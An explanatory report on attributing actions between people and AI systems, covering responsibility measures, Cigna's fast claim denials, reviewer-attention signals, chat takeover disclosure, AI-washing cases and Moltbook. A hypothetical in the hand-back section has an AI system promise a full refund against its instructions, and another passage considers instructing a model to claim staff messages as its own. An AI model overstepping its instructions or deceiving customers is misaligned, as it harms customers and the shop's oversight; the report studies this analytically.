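The employee in the last row might as well toss a coin. The measure rises with a person's independence from the machine, whether or not the person exercises any judgement. It gives 0% to an employee who never looks at the cases and to one who studies each of them and finds the software always right.

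The measure is an average over many events, so it can't give a score for a single one. Douer and Meyer intended this. They object that a 1/(*N* + 1) measure is calculated afterwards from one known set of actions, whereas a designer needs to know how much a person will contribute on average in future. Their own model assumes that the person and the machine behave in a stable way, so it suits a settled routine better than an employee's first week.

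The score also depends on how the investigator describes the action. Suppose the wheelchair approaches many pillars, and each time the rider and the software independently steer 10° left or right with equal probability. Because the rider's weight is 0.25, the chair always goes to the side the software chose, so the rider's responsibility for the side is 0%. But the chair turns 10° when the two agree and only 5° when they disagree, so the rider's responsibility for the exact angle is 50%. The investigator has to decide which description fits the dispute before calculating the score.

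Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students who played quality inspectors. The students looked at rectangles and decided whether each was an intact or a defective item. Defective items tended to be longer. A program showed its own classification as a red or green square. Each student worked with two programs. The better one flagged 87% of defective items and wrongly flagged 13% of intact ones, while the weaker one flagged 69% and 31%. For half the students, the lengths of intact and defective items overlapped less, which made the task easier.

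| Student's own ability | Program | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Better | 12% | 46% |
| High | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| High | Better | 47% | 60% |

The prediction assumes a person who makes the best possible use of the program. It was fairly close in most cases but far too low for students who were weak inspectors and had a good program. They relied too much on their own judgment and would have done better by copying the program. A high score for human responsibility is therefore not always desirable, and a deployer that set a minimum score might get more mistakes.

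For one disputed action, an investigator should start with the but-for test and use the degree of responsibility when two contributions would each have been enough to cause it. The information-based measure is more useful for checking whether an arrangement gives its operators anything to decide.

### Approval in 1.2 seconds

The students in the experiment saw every item, learned immediately whether they had judged it correctly, and had a chance of winning more money if they did well. An approver at work may have none of these advantages.

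In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the US health insurer Cigna rejected some of its members' claims. A system called PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checked claims against a list of the tests and procedures Cigna considered suitable for each illness. When a claim didn't match, the system marked it for denial and sent it to a company doctor to sign off. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000.

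At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Cigna gave its doctors longer for prior authorisations, which are requests to approve expensive treatments in advance. Its dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for each, according to an article republished by the campaign group PNHP, and some doctors complained that this was too short to do the job well. At four minutes a claim, the doctor with 121,000 denials would have needed about 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work.

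A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 denials took ten seconds. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches and saw no patient records. If the doctors also did not see each claim on screen, the approver field for those denials should contain "none", regardless of whose signature was on the letter.

People had made decisions about these claims earlier. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its officials estimated that adding it would cause more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and the company added it. Whoever approved that change had far more influence over a later denial of the test than the doctor who signed the denial. An investigator who looks only at signatures will miss that person, so the record of each denial should link to the version of the list in force at the time and to whoever approved it.

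Cigna disputes much of this account. It told ProPublica that the system was meant to speed up payments, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by Cigna members. It said that its doctors signed a denial only if they agreed with it after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. The members called the process "superficial rubber-stamping". In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PXDX was an "algorithm". Whether PXDX counts as an algorithm makes little difference to attribution, since a list that automatically picks out claims for denial can determine the result either way.

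The members' insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because doctors used the system. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rejected that reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even oversee the algorithm. On a motion to dismiss, the court had to assume the members' allegations were true, so it did not find that the doctors had worked this way.

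Three of the six members lost their claims about PXDX for lack of records. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PXDX denial produced a particular kind of letter and that Cigna had no such letters for these three. The members suspected that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of the system, but they had no evidence, and the court accepted that PXDX had not reviewed their insurance claims. The court probably could not have concluded otherwise, but the outcome shows how much depends on records that only the deployer controls.

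The case has not established how the doctors worked. In August 2026, the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that arguments over whether the members can sue as a class run until March 2027. By the time of that filing, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. A similar case against the company is under way in Connecticut.

### Signs that a reviewer decided something

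Review time is the easiest sign to collect. Most people need about ten seconds to read a 40-word approval prompt, so a much faster click shows that the employee didn't read it all. A slow approval is much weaker evidence that they did, because they may have been doing something else. For batches, the system should record how long each item was visible. If a doctor approves 50 claims in an average of 1.2 seconds each, they may have glanced at every claim, or they may have studied the first for a minute and signed the other 49 unseen.

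The edit rate is the share of actions that a reviewer changes before approving them, and the overrule rate is the share they reject. Low rates are suspicious only if the actions contain mistakes to find. Suppose 2% of the shop's proposed refunds are wrong and a careful employee catches nine out of ten of those. The chance that this employee would approve 500 refunds in a row is

(1 − 0.02 × 0.9)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01%

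An employee who approves 500 refunds in a row is almost certainly not checking carefully, unless wrong refunds are very rare. If only one in 10,000 is wrong, even a perfect reviewer would usually approve all 500.

Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code normally asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests. Most of the commands may have been harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, found that new users let the tool approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping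 in, which may be a sensible way to supervise but doesn't mean that they approved each action.

Decisions reversed on appeal are some evidence of mistakes that reviewers missed. In a later article on PXDX, ProPublica reported that a member of Congress had written a letter citing a reversal rate of about 80% for certain denials of prior authorisation by Cigna. Those were not PXDX denials, and the member described only what the figures would suggest if they were typical. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial, so most mistakes would not have shown up in a reversal rate.

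A deployer can get better evidence by planting mistakes. The shop could mix 20 wrong refunds with 20 correct ones, block payment on all 40, and send them to an employee as ordinary work. An employee who rejects 18 of the wrong ones and one of the correct ones is clearly reading them. One who rejects two of each is not telling them apart, and one who approves all 40 is probably not reading them. This test distinguishes a careful employee who agrees with good software from one who never looks, which the information-based measure cannot do.

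These rates describe a reviewer's habits, so they can't prove that the employee read one particular refund. The deployer should also examine its own part before blaming a reviewer. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PXDX cases, and that kind of pressure encourages people to approve without reading.

### Drafts that one party edits

For text, the obvious measure of each party's contribution is the share of words they wrote or changed. It is easy to calculate and often badly misleading. Suppose the AI system in the refund chat drafts this reply, which is 20 words long:

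> Thank you for sending the photos. I'm sorry the desk arrived damaged. We will not refund the full purchase price.

An employee who deletes "not" from the AI system's draft changes 5% of the words and turns a refusal into a full refund. If the employee replaces every word of the first two sentences and leaves the third alone, they change 60% of the words but none of the shop's obligations. A shop that relied on word counts would wrongly attribute the promise to the AI system in the first case and the refusal to the employee in the second.

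The same thing happens when the AI system is the editor. An employee might type "offer up to 30%" and ask the software to make it polite. If the software returns a 40-word message that includes "up to 30%", the offer is still the employee's, even though the software wrote nearly all the words. If the software drops "up to", it turns a maximum into a fixed amount, and the extra money offered is attributable to the software.

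The shop should therefore compare what the versions commit it to. It can list the terms that someone might dispute, such as the amount, the deadline and any conditions, and find the version in which each term first appeared in its final form. Whoever wrote that version produced the term. The other party may have approved it. For example, an employee who rewords only the greeting above an AI system's promise and sends the message has approved the promise. Software can flag changed numbers and deleted words such as "not" for a person to check, but it will sometimes miss a condition that someone has moved or reworded.

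The but-for test works well on drafts because an investigator can undo an edit and read the result. Putting "not" back removes the promise, so the employee's deletion was decisive. If the employee had also added "you'll get all your money back" at the end, the investigator would have to undo both edits to remove the promise. Each edit would then score 1/2, but the promise would still be entirely the employee's because they made both. If the AI system had added that sentence instead, it and the employee would each have made the promise independently. If a draft went back and forth between the employee and the AI system, the shop needs every version to apply the test.

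## Telling the customer, and the AI, who is speaking

If the shop has kept every draft and version, it can work out afterwards who produced a promise. The customer in the refund chat needed to know sooner, when deciding whether to accept 30% or ask for more. The information would also have helped the AI system, because after the hand-back it had to answer a customer who had been bargaining with an employee.

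### How a chat passes from software to a person

Customer-service software usually passes a chat to a person because the customer asks for one, the request needs authority the software lacks, or a program flags the software as failing. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, with 647 workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. An algorithm escalated chats when the AI system couldn't solve the problem or the customer had expressed frustration. Workers maintained service quality when they took over unsolved problems but were less effective with frustrated customers. This is another reason to log the cause of each takeover, because a manager may otherwise blame an employee for a chat that went wrong before the employee joined.

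Many services tell the customer when an employee takes over from the software. A service can try to hide the transfer by keeping the same name and picture, but the customer may notice the pause while the employee reads the chat. A holding message covers the pause. One telecommunications company used "Currently looking for an answer to your question", which was true but didn't mention that a person was looking. Sometimes the customer has little to notice because the employee only clicks to confirm an answer the software suggested.

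### What customers do when they know

That company took part in the most informative experiment on the subject. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) studied 8,966 customers who used the company's website chat over two weeks in February 2019. The chat introduced itself as "Lisa, an automated chatbot". If the software was more than 95% confident that it had understood a message, it sent a prepared answer. Otherwise an employee confirmed, edited or replaced the software's suggestion, and the customer received the answer under Lisa's name. Employees stepped in during 60.8% of chats. Before the experiment, the company had not told customers that employees were involved.

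The researchers randomly assigned customers to see a notice at the start that a human colleague might answer, a notice each time an employee stepped in, both, or neither.

| Notice | Words per customer message | Employee replies per chat | Employee time per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 minutes |
| At the start | 8.8 | 1.03 | 0.88 minutes |
| When an employee steps in | 7.2 | 1.02 | 0.90 minutes |
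| Both | 8.9 | 1.26 | 1.05 minutes |

Customers who knew about the employees wrote to Lisa more as they would to a person, in longer and more natural sentences. The effects on style were small, with standardised sizes of 0.143 for the notice at the start and 0.066 for the step-in notice. Gnewuch and colleagues argue that the chatbot understood these messages less well and so passed more of them to employees. They estimate that disclosure raised the cost of human involvement by 38% to 70%, which matches the rise in employee replies.

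Their explanation fits the notice at the start better than the step-in notice. Customers who saw only the step-in notice wrote messages of almost the same average length as those who saw no notice, but employees replied to them 38% more often. These customers may have asked more questions once they knew a person was there.

Disclosure did not significantly affect whether customers got their problems solved. Chats with either notice lasted about a minute longer, and customers who saw the notice at the start wrote in a slightly more negative tone. They were also more likely to ask for a person, but only 3.3% of all chats contained such a request.

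The drawbacks of disclosure may be smaller today. Lisa matched each message to a fixed list of purposes and handled long sentences poorly. Current language models handle them well, so more natural messages should create less extra work for employees. Customers' wish to make a good impression on an unseen person has probably changed less.

Gnewuch and colleagues tested that motive in an online experiment with 288 people, who asked a fictitious company about an unexpectedly high phone bill. On a seven-point scale, participants' concern about making a good impression averaged 2.7 without a notice and between 3.5 and 3.7 with one or both notices. Most participants said they would want to know about human involvement and would feel fooled if they later found out that a company had deliberately hidden it.

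No employee took part in this experiment. After the step-in notice, the software waited 50 seconds, about as long as an employee would have taken, and then sent a programmed answer. Participants who saw the notice rated their belief that a person had been involved at 5.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for those who saw no notice. Customers believe these notices and can't check them, so a notice is weak evidence of who wrote the next message.

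### At the start, at each change, or on each message

The shop could tell its customer who is speaking in several ways.

| Notice | What the customer in the refund chat would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | Software or a member of staff may answer | Doesn't identify the writer of any reply |
| At each change | A person joined after reply 4 and left after reply 8 | Easy to scroll past, and missing from a screenshot of reply 10 |
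| On each message | Staff offered 30% and software promised a full refund | Needs an accurate label for drafts that both parties shaped |

A notice at the start appropriately leaves customers unsure, because it tells them only that a person might take part. In a separate test of the notices, 120 people watched recorded chats and rated their belief that a person was involved at 1.5 out of 7 with no notice, 3.8 with the notice at the start and 6.2 with the step-in notice.

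An early notice does have one advantage. Gnewuch and colleagues cite a study by Huang and Dootson, who found that customers became more aggressive when they did not learn that they could reach an employee until after a chatbot had failed.

Notices must mark both when an employee takes over and when the employee hands control back to the AI. The telecommunications company's step-in notice announced only that an employee was arriving. If the shop did the same, the customer would learn before reply 5 that a person had joined, but not after reply 8 that the AI had resumed, and would reasonably take the full refund in reply 10 for that person's promise. This is worse than giving no notice, because the customer would think the software's replies carried the employee's authority.

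Labels on each message avoid this problem and stay visible in a screenshot or a forwarded email. Gnewuch and colleagues didn't test them, so it isn't clear how many customers would read them. The shop should still use them, along with a short line at each change. The switch should supply the labels. "AI", "Staff" and "AI draft, sent by staff" would cover most replies. The shop should change the last label to "checked by staff" only if the employee has had time to check the draft. None of these labels requires the employee's name.

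### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. AI providers must inform people when they are interacting with an AI system, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026). Providers must design the system to give this information no later than the first interaction, unless it is obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are interacting with an AI.

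Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*, a law firm's guide, lists four separate obligations in Article 50 of the AI Act. It notes that the Digital Omnibus, the EU's recent package of delays to the Act, left them largely unchanged. The main exception is the duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to comply with it (European Commission, 2026). Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Mondaq, 2026).

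On 20 July, the European Commission approved the content of its guidelines but did not formally adopt them, according to its cover note of that date, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). Formal adoption was to follow once every translation was ready, and the guidelines would apply only from then. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, which described the guidelines as non-binding, announced that the Commission had already adopted them on 20 July.

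Article 50 is easiest to apply to a chat that software conducts alone. If the refund chat began with "You are chatting with an AI assistant", the shop would probably have met the duty for replies 1 to 4. Replies 5 to 8 came from a person, so the notice would be false for them, but the article has no rule about correcting it because its purpose is to reveal software. Replies 9 to 12 are harder. On a literal reading, the shop need not repeat the information because the customer received it at the first interaction. But if the employee had introduced themselves by name in reply 5, the customer would no longer have known that software was writing reply 10, so the safer reading is that the shop must tell them again.

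AI drafts sent by a person raise another doubt, since the customer may not be interacting directly with the AI system. The article's separate rule on published text may indicate how regulators would view nominal review. It exempts AI-written text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026) explained that the draft guidelines would require substantive oversight with clear accountability, not just a simple human "check". An employee who approves a draft in two seconds would not meet that standard.

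The leading US rules come from the states and differ in what triggers them.

| State rule | When a business must disclose AI |
|---|---|
| California, bot law of 2018 | When it would otherwise use a bot to deceive people deliberately about its artificial identity, to influence a sale or a vote |
| Utah, as amended in 2025 | When a customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a person; at the outset in some high-risk dealings with licensed professions |
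| Maine, 2025 | When a chatbot used in trade could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is a person |
| New York, AI companions, 2025 | At the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues |
| California, AI companions, 2026 | When a reasonable person could mistake the companion for a human; every three hours for users known to be minors |

California's older law defines a bot as an account in which "all or substantially all" of the actions are not the result of a person. An employee wrote a third of the replies in the refund chat, so the shop could argue that its account isn't a bot, even though software made the larger promise. Maine's rule handles shared control better because it depends on what the customer would believe. Utah's rule depends on the customer getting an honest answer when they ask. The AI system can answer honestly about itself, but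 it can't tell the customer who wrote reply 7 if nobody has told it.

None of these rules was written for a person posing as AI, and the companion laws can make matters worse, because a company that shows the required notice while a worker types the messages is telling its users something false. General consumer law fits better. In both the EU and the US, it prohibits misleading customers in ways likely to affect their decisions, whether a person poses as AI or an AI poses as a person. It is hard, though, to show that the deception made a difference. A customer who wanted a refund may not care who granted it, but one who described an illness to what they thought was a machine probably would care that a stranger was reading. Gnewuch and colleagues note that people feel less judged by chatbots and tell them more about sensitive subjects, so a business that hides its staff obtains information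 that customers might have kept from a person.

### People presented as AI

The best-documented cases of people working behind supposed AI reached the authorities through investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto Automation had misled investors about Presto Voice, a system it sold for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of Presto's own technology converted the customer's speech to text and displayed it to workers in places such as the Philippines and India, who entered the order. The system then read a confirmation back to the customer.

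From September 2022, this version needed a worker for every order. In filings between October 2022 and May 2023, however, Presto claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. Presto began to test a more advanced version in June 2023, but it still needed workers to enter about 70% of orders during the rest of that year.

Presto also reported that more than 95% of orders went through without intervention, but it counted only intervention by restaurant staff. Suppose restaurant staff helped with four orders out of 100, and remote workers entered all 100. Presto would report a 96% "non-intervention" rate, although people had entered every order. In January 2023 an executive objected internally that "AI is doing NONE of the work". In terms of the four roles, the workers produced the orders and the software produced the voice that customers heard, so a customer who received the wrong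 burger would naturally have blamed the software for a worker's mistake.

Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings but accepted an order to stop such violations. The D&O Diary, a blog on company directors' liability, reports that Presto paid no civil penalty.

In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, whose app promised to complete purchases on any shopping site with one tap. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* alleges that Saniger raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI made the purchases, when the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made them by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and told employees that the figure was a trade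 secret. If the allegations are true, the company knew from its own measurements how much of the work people were doing, and concealed it.

*The First Real Test* (2026), a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, adds that Saniger allegedly prioritized investors' own orders so that the service would seem to work smoothly. If so, an investor who tested the app would have learned little about the service ordinary customers received.

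Saniger pleaded not guilty, as MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported in December. According to Quinn Emanuel, both the criminal case and the SEC's civil case were still at an early stage in June 2026. Motions in the criminal case were due in September, and a court conference was set for 5 November. White & Case's *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* contrasts the charges with an earlier settlement on similar facts, apparently Presto's, which rested on negligence and involved no fine. The prosecution alleges deliberate deception, which is harder to prove than negligence, and a trial would test whether the records support the allegation.

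Neither case settled what the companies owed their users. Nate's users may have had the stronger complaint. They expected software to enter their delivery and payment details, but if the indictment is right, contractors they didn't know about were completing those purchases.

### Workers who wrote as companions

Accounts from the workers themselves are rarer. In *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor*, Asia (2025) describes working as a chat moderator in Kenya, which turned out to mean having intimate conversations with lonely people under invented identities. According to Outsource Accelerator, a trade news site, the job involved playing three to five personas at once, sometimes of different genders, and maintaining a backstory for each over several days. Asia earned $0.05 a message and had to type at least 40 words a minute, while a dashboard tracked the output.

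The testimony does not prove that AI companions are really people, as some headlines claim. *Are NSFW AI Companions Actually Just Exploited Workers in Developing Countries?*, a post on the personal blog brennan.day, quotes a passage in which Asia suspects that users took the personas for AI companions. Users may instead have thought they were talking to the person in the profile, which would be an older kind of deception. Asia could not tell what they believed because the platform controlled what both sides saw.

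A company that pays five cents a message has to record who sent each one, so it could probably identify the writer of any line in a conversation. The people who confided in these personas had no access to those records.

### What the model sees after a hand-back

The AI system in the refund chat can have as little information as the customer about who wrote each reply. Its transcript uses markers to separate the shop's instructions, the customer's messages and the model's replies. Many formats have no marker for staff, so the simplest design labels the staff member's replies, 5 to 8, as the model's.

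Suppose the shop's instructions tell the model to pass all refund requests to staff. After reply 8, the customer writes that the desk is unusable and that 30% is not enough. In the transcript, the model appears to have offered 30% three replies earlier, despite its instructions, and nobody objected. A model trained on text in which speakers mostly behave consistently is likely to continue in the same way. It treats refunds as something it may grant and 30% as the opening offer, and in reply 10 it promises a full refund to settle the complaint.

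On this account, the employee did nothing wrong and the model did roughly what the transcript implied it could do. The main fault lies with whoever designed the chat software to label both writers' messages the same way. The transcript alone can't prove this explanation, because a model may also ignore its instructions when nothing in the transcript encourages it to.

The missing labels also affect what the model tells the customer. If the customer asks in message 11 whether the same representative made both offers, the model will probably say yes, because that is what its transcript shows. The shop would then have given the customer a false answer.

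### Whether models recognise their own words

The shop might not need to label replies 5 to 8 if the model could tell that it had not written them, for example by recognising its own style. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed language models pairs of summaries and asked each model which one it had written. GPT-4 picked its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two weaker models passed 90% after training on 500 examples.

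Later results were less encouraging. In 2025 Bai and colleagues tested whether ten models could identify which model had written a text. Only four ever named themselves as the author, and accuracy was rarely better than chance. Most answers named the GPT or Claude families, whichever model had written the text.

A customer-service chat is a harder test than either of these because the model has no second version to compare, nobody asks it who wrote the reply, and the messages are short and formulaic. In Gnewuch and colleagues' experiment at a telecommunications company, employees used the same prepared answers as the chatbot, so many of their replies had no personal style to recognise.

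A model might instead compare the text with what it had been about to write. Anthropic tested this in October 2025 by inserting words into Claude models' responses. In one example, the researchers gave the model a sentence about a crooked painting, asked for the first word that came to mind, inserted "bread" as its answer, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. The researchers then repeated the test, but added the pattern that normally represents bread to the model's internal activity before the answer. The model now accepted the word as its own more often and made up a reason for it. Its judgement therefore seems to have depended partly on its earlier internal activity and not only on how odd the word looked.

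In a related test from the same study, researchers added a concept to the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Under the best settings, the model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Later that year, Hahami, Jain and Sinha found the same rate in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, but performance collapsed when they changed the question slightly, for example by offering a choice of answers. The smaller model was better at judging how strongly they had added a concept, with up to 70% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing.

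These figures come from models that newer ones have replaced, and the most capable Claude models did best in Anthropic's tests, so the ability may have improved. It would still be a poor basis for attribution, because the better the employee's reply fits the conversation, the less there is for the model to notice. "Bread" stands out after a sentence about a painting, but "We can offer you a 30% refund" is what a representative might say about a damaged desk.

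### Author tags and a hand-back note

The chat software already has a record of who wrote each reply, so it should pass that information to the model. The simplest method is to tag each of the employee's messages in the transcript with "written by staff". Some suppliers' formats have a name field that can hold the tag. The software shouldn't group the employee's messages with the customer's, because the model might then attribute the 30% proposal to the customer.

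A tag shows who made an offer but not whether it still stands or whether the model may improve it. A model that sees only the tag could make the opposite mistake and tell the customer that it can't confirm what a colleague said. The shop can prevent both errors with a short note at the hand-back, placed among its instructions to the model:

> Staff wrote replies 5 to 8. In reply 7 they offered a 30% refund, which still stands. The customer has not accepted it. You may not increase the offer. If the customer asks for more, pass the chat back to staff.

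Software can write the first sentence from the control-state log. It can also draft the sentence about the offer, but the employee should confirm it before handing back control, because the model would treat any error in it as fact. The limit on further offers should come from the shop's standing rules, so that a hurried employee can't leave it out. If the software drops early messages to save space in a long chat, it must keep the note. The log should keep the exact note with reply 10, in the field for input received.

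Tags can also cause mislabelling, because language models copy patterns in their transcripts. After four messages marked "written by staff", the model may start its next reply with the same words. If the software passed them on, the customer would see an AI reply labelled as a person's. The software should remove any tag the model writes and use only the switch to set the labels the customer sees.

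If a shop tells the model that an employee took over but hides this from the customer, the model may reveal it by writing "as my colleague offered". The shop could prevent this by instructing the model to claim the employee's messages as its own, but then it would be telling its software to deceive the customer, which goes further than leaving something out. Telling both the model and the customer about the takeover is much simpler.

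A clear note makes the mistake in reply 10 less likely but can't rule it out, because models sometimes fail to follow instructions. The switch should therefore also hold any AI-written message that mentions a refund until an employee approves it. How far a promise binds the shop once the customer has received it is a legal question, and an internal note that the customer never saw may not help the shop much.

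## Inferring who acted without the logs

The shop in the refund chat can check its control-state log, its drafts and the instructions it gave the model, but the customer has only the text and arrival times of twelve replies. Researchers, journalists and people who run other websites are usually in the customer's position. They can often tell that software sent something, but whether a person had told it what to send is much harder to determine.

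### A private instruction could explain any post

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behind the Prompt* that no outsider can classify a single post as autonomous or directed. A post is autonomous if the AI system produced it by its own reasoning, and directed if the system carried out instructions a person wrote in private. For any autonomous post, a person could have told the system to write about that topic, in that forum's style, at about that time, and everything an outsider can see (the text, time, forum, votes and replies) would have looked the same.

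Real instructions range from "be helpful" to "post this text at 3 p.m." Zerhoudi and colleagues consider only these two extremes, because an observer who can't tell them apart couldn't distinguish the cases in between either. But those intermediate cases matter for attribution. Someone who dictates the text has produced at least part of the post, while someone who wrote "be helpful" a month ago is at most its initiator.

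The argument assumes that the instructions can say anything, that outsiders can't see them, and that the person wrote them before the observation began. A platform that published its accounts' instructions would remove much of the uncertainty. The assumption about timing leads to an exception for fast reactions to unexpected events. Suppose a payment service fails at 09:00:00 and an account posts about the failure at 09:00:04. Nobody can notice an outage, write an instruction and send it in four seconds, so the post is more likely to be autonomous. A slow reaction doesn't show that the person was involved, since the AI system may not have checked the news for an hour. Even the four-second post may have been instructed, because the person could have written "post about any outage" the week before.

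The argument rules out certainty, but it doesn't make the two explanations equally likely. A person could dictate a dull weather summary every four hours for a month, but few would bother. An observer could estimate the odds from how often people direct posts and how those posts tend to differ from the rest. That requires a set of posts with recorded origins, which outsiders rarely have.

Rates across many accounts are easier to establish. If researchers measure a yes-or-no trait in *n* independently sampled accounts, the chance that the measured share is wrong by more than *ε* is at most

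2·exp(−2*nε*²)

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared two groups of about 18,750 accounts each, one with strong signs of validation, such as a verified email address and a good reputation score, and one with weak signs. With that many accounts, the chance of an error above one percentage point is below 5%. The first group posted in twice as many communities on average (2.31 against 1.15). But the researchers sorted the accounts by validation, not by who directed them, so the comparison can't show how much of either group's activity people directed.

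### Moltbook

Those accounts came from Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026 and is meant only for AI systems. A person sets up each account. Software called OpenClaw runs the AI system at intervals, in a cycle called the heartbeat, to read the site and decide whether to post. Within days, accounts were debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity, and Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

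People had several ways to influence these posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the configuration files in which owners set an account's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and notes that some owners probably left much more latitude than others. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), an interview study, quotes one user's AI system describing their arrangement: "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine". People could also post without using the AI system. Security researchers found that the site's database was open to anyone and that about 17,000 people owned the claimed 1.5 million accounts. Journalists at 404 Media found that a person could post directly as any of those accounts.

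In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate human influence from autonomous activity using only the timing of posts. An AI system that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, and a person who prompts it at will should make them less even. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean, so a perfectly regular account scores 0.

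| Coefficient of variation | Li's classification | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Ambiguous | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

These 9,838 accounts are the ones with at least five posts. The other 82% of accounts posted too rarely to classify.

Li also traced six themes that had made headlines. None began with a clearly regular account, and three began with irregular ones. The first account to post anti-human manifestos had an ambiguous score of 0.88, but Li attributed the theme to people because its share of posts fell sevenfold after the site closed for a few days. The phrase "my human" fell almost fourfold over the same period, but Li attributed it to the site's suggested topics. Li may well be right that people staged most of what made the news, but better evidence came from a researcher at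 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist.

### The shutdown as a check

Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, so the main check used an unplanned shutdown. The security breach forced Moltbook offline on 31 January, and the site cancelled every account's login token before it reopened on 3 February. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation that people were behind the irregular accounts.

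However, by Li's description, every account needed its owner to log it in again. The order of return therefore reflects how quickly owners noticed the restart, and a fully automated account would have been among the first to return if its owner watched it closely. Li contradicts this description elsewhere, writing that heartbeat-driven accounts needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people did. Li also reports an overall rate of 36.9%, which doesn't match the 54.8% in the main result, and a 44-hour shutdown whose start and end times are about 68 hours apart.

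A more serious problem is that the shutdown makes accounts look irregular. Suppose an account posts exactly every four hours for seven days in total, with one 48-hour gap while the site is down. It has 42 intervals of four hours and one of 48, which gives a coefficient of about 1.3. Li's method would classify this mechanical account as human-influenced. Li removed intervals shorter than a second but describes no correction for the shutdown. Only accounts that posted both before and after the shutdown have this gap, so early returners could look irregular even if nobody had prompted them.

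Li's other signals don't support the timing either. Neither promotional language and similar markers in the posts nor the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts were significantly associated with it. Li interprets the signals as capturing different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, but if they all measured human influence, they should agree at least a little. Without posts of known origin, nobody can tell which signals work, if any.

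Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, examined the 100 busiest accounts that were still active near the end of a 40-day period. Of these, 99 were irregular but apparently automated. The busiest took 58,995 actions, with a median of 0.012 seconds between them. The comparison with Li is not exact, because this study counted comments as well as posts and set the threshold for irregularity at 0.7. It still shows that software can act in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, which produces a high coefficient even when no person is involved. *Form Without Function* also gives OpenClaw's default heartbeat as 30 minutes, whereas Li assumed at least four hours. It found that the site changed its instructions to AI systems six times in those 40 days, which would have made an account that followed every change look less regular.

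Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, lists other innocent causes of irregular posting. Another account may mention the AI system and wake it early, the site may limit how fast it can post, or the owner's laptop may shut down. Lewis argues that regularity can settle whether an account is automated, but that irregularity is only evidence. One account in the study posted two comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart, which nobody could do by hand. But a person could have written both in advance and left a script to post them, so neither regularity nor such speed shows who decided what to say.

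### One takeover among six posts

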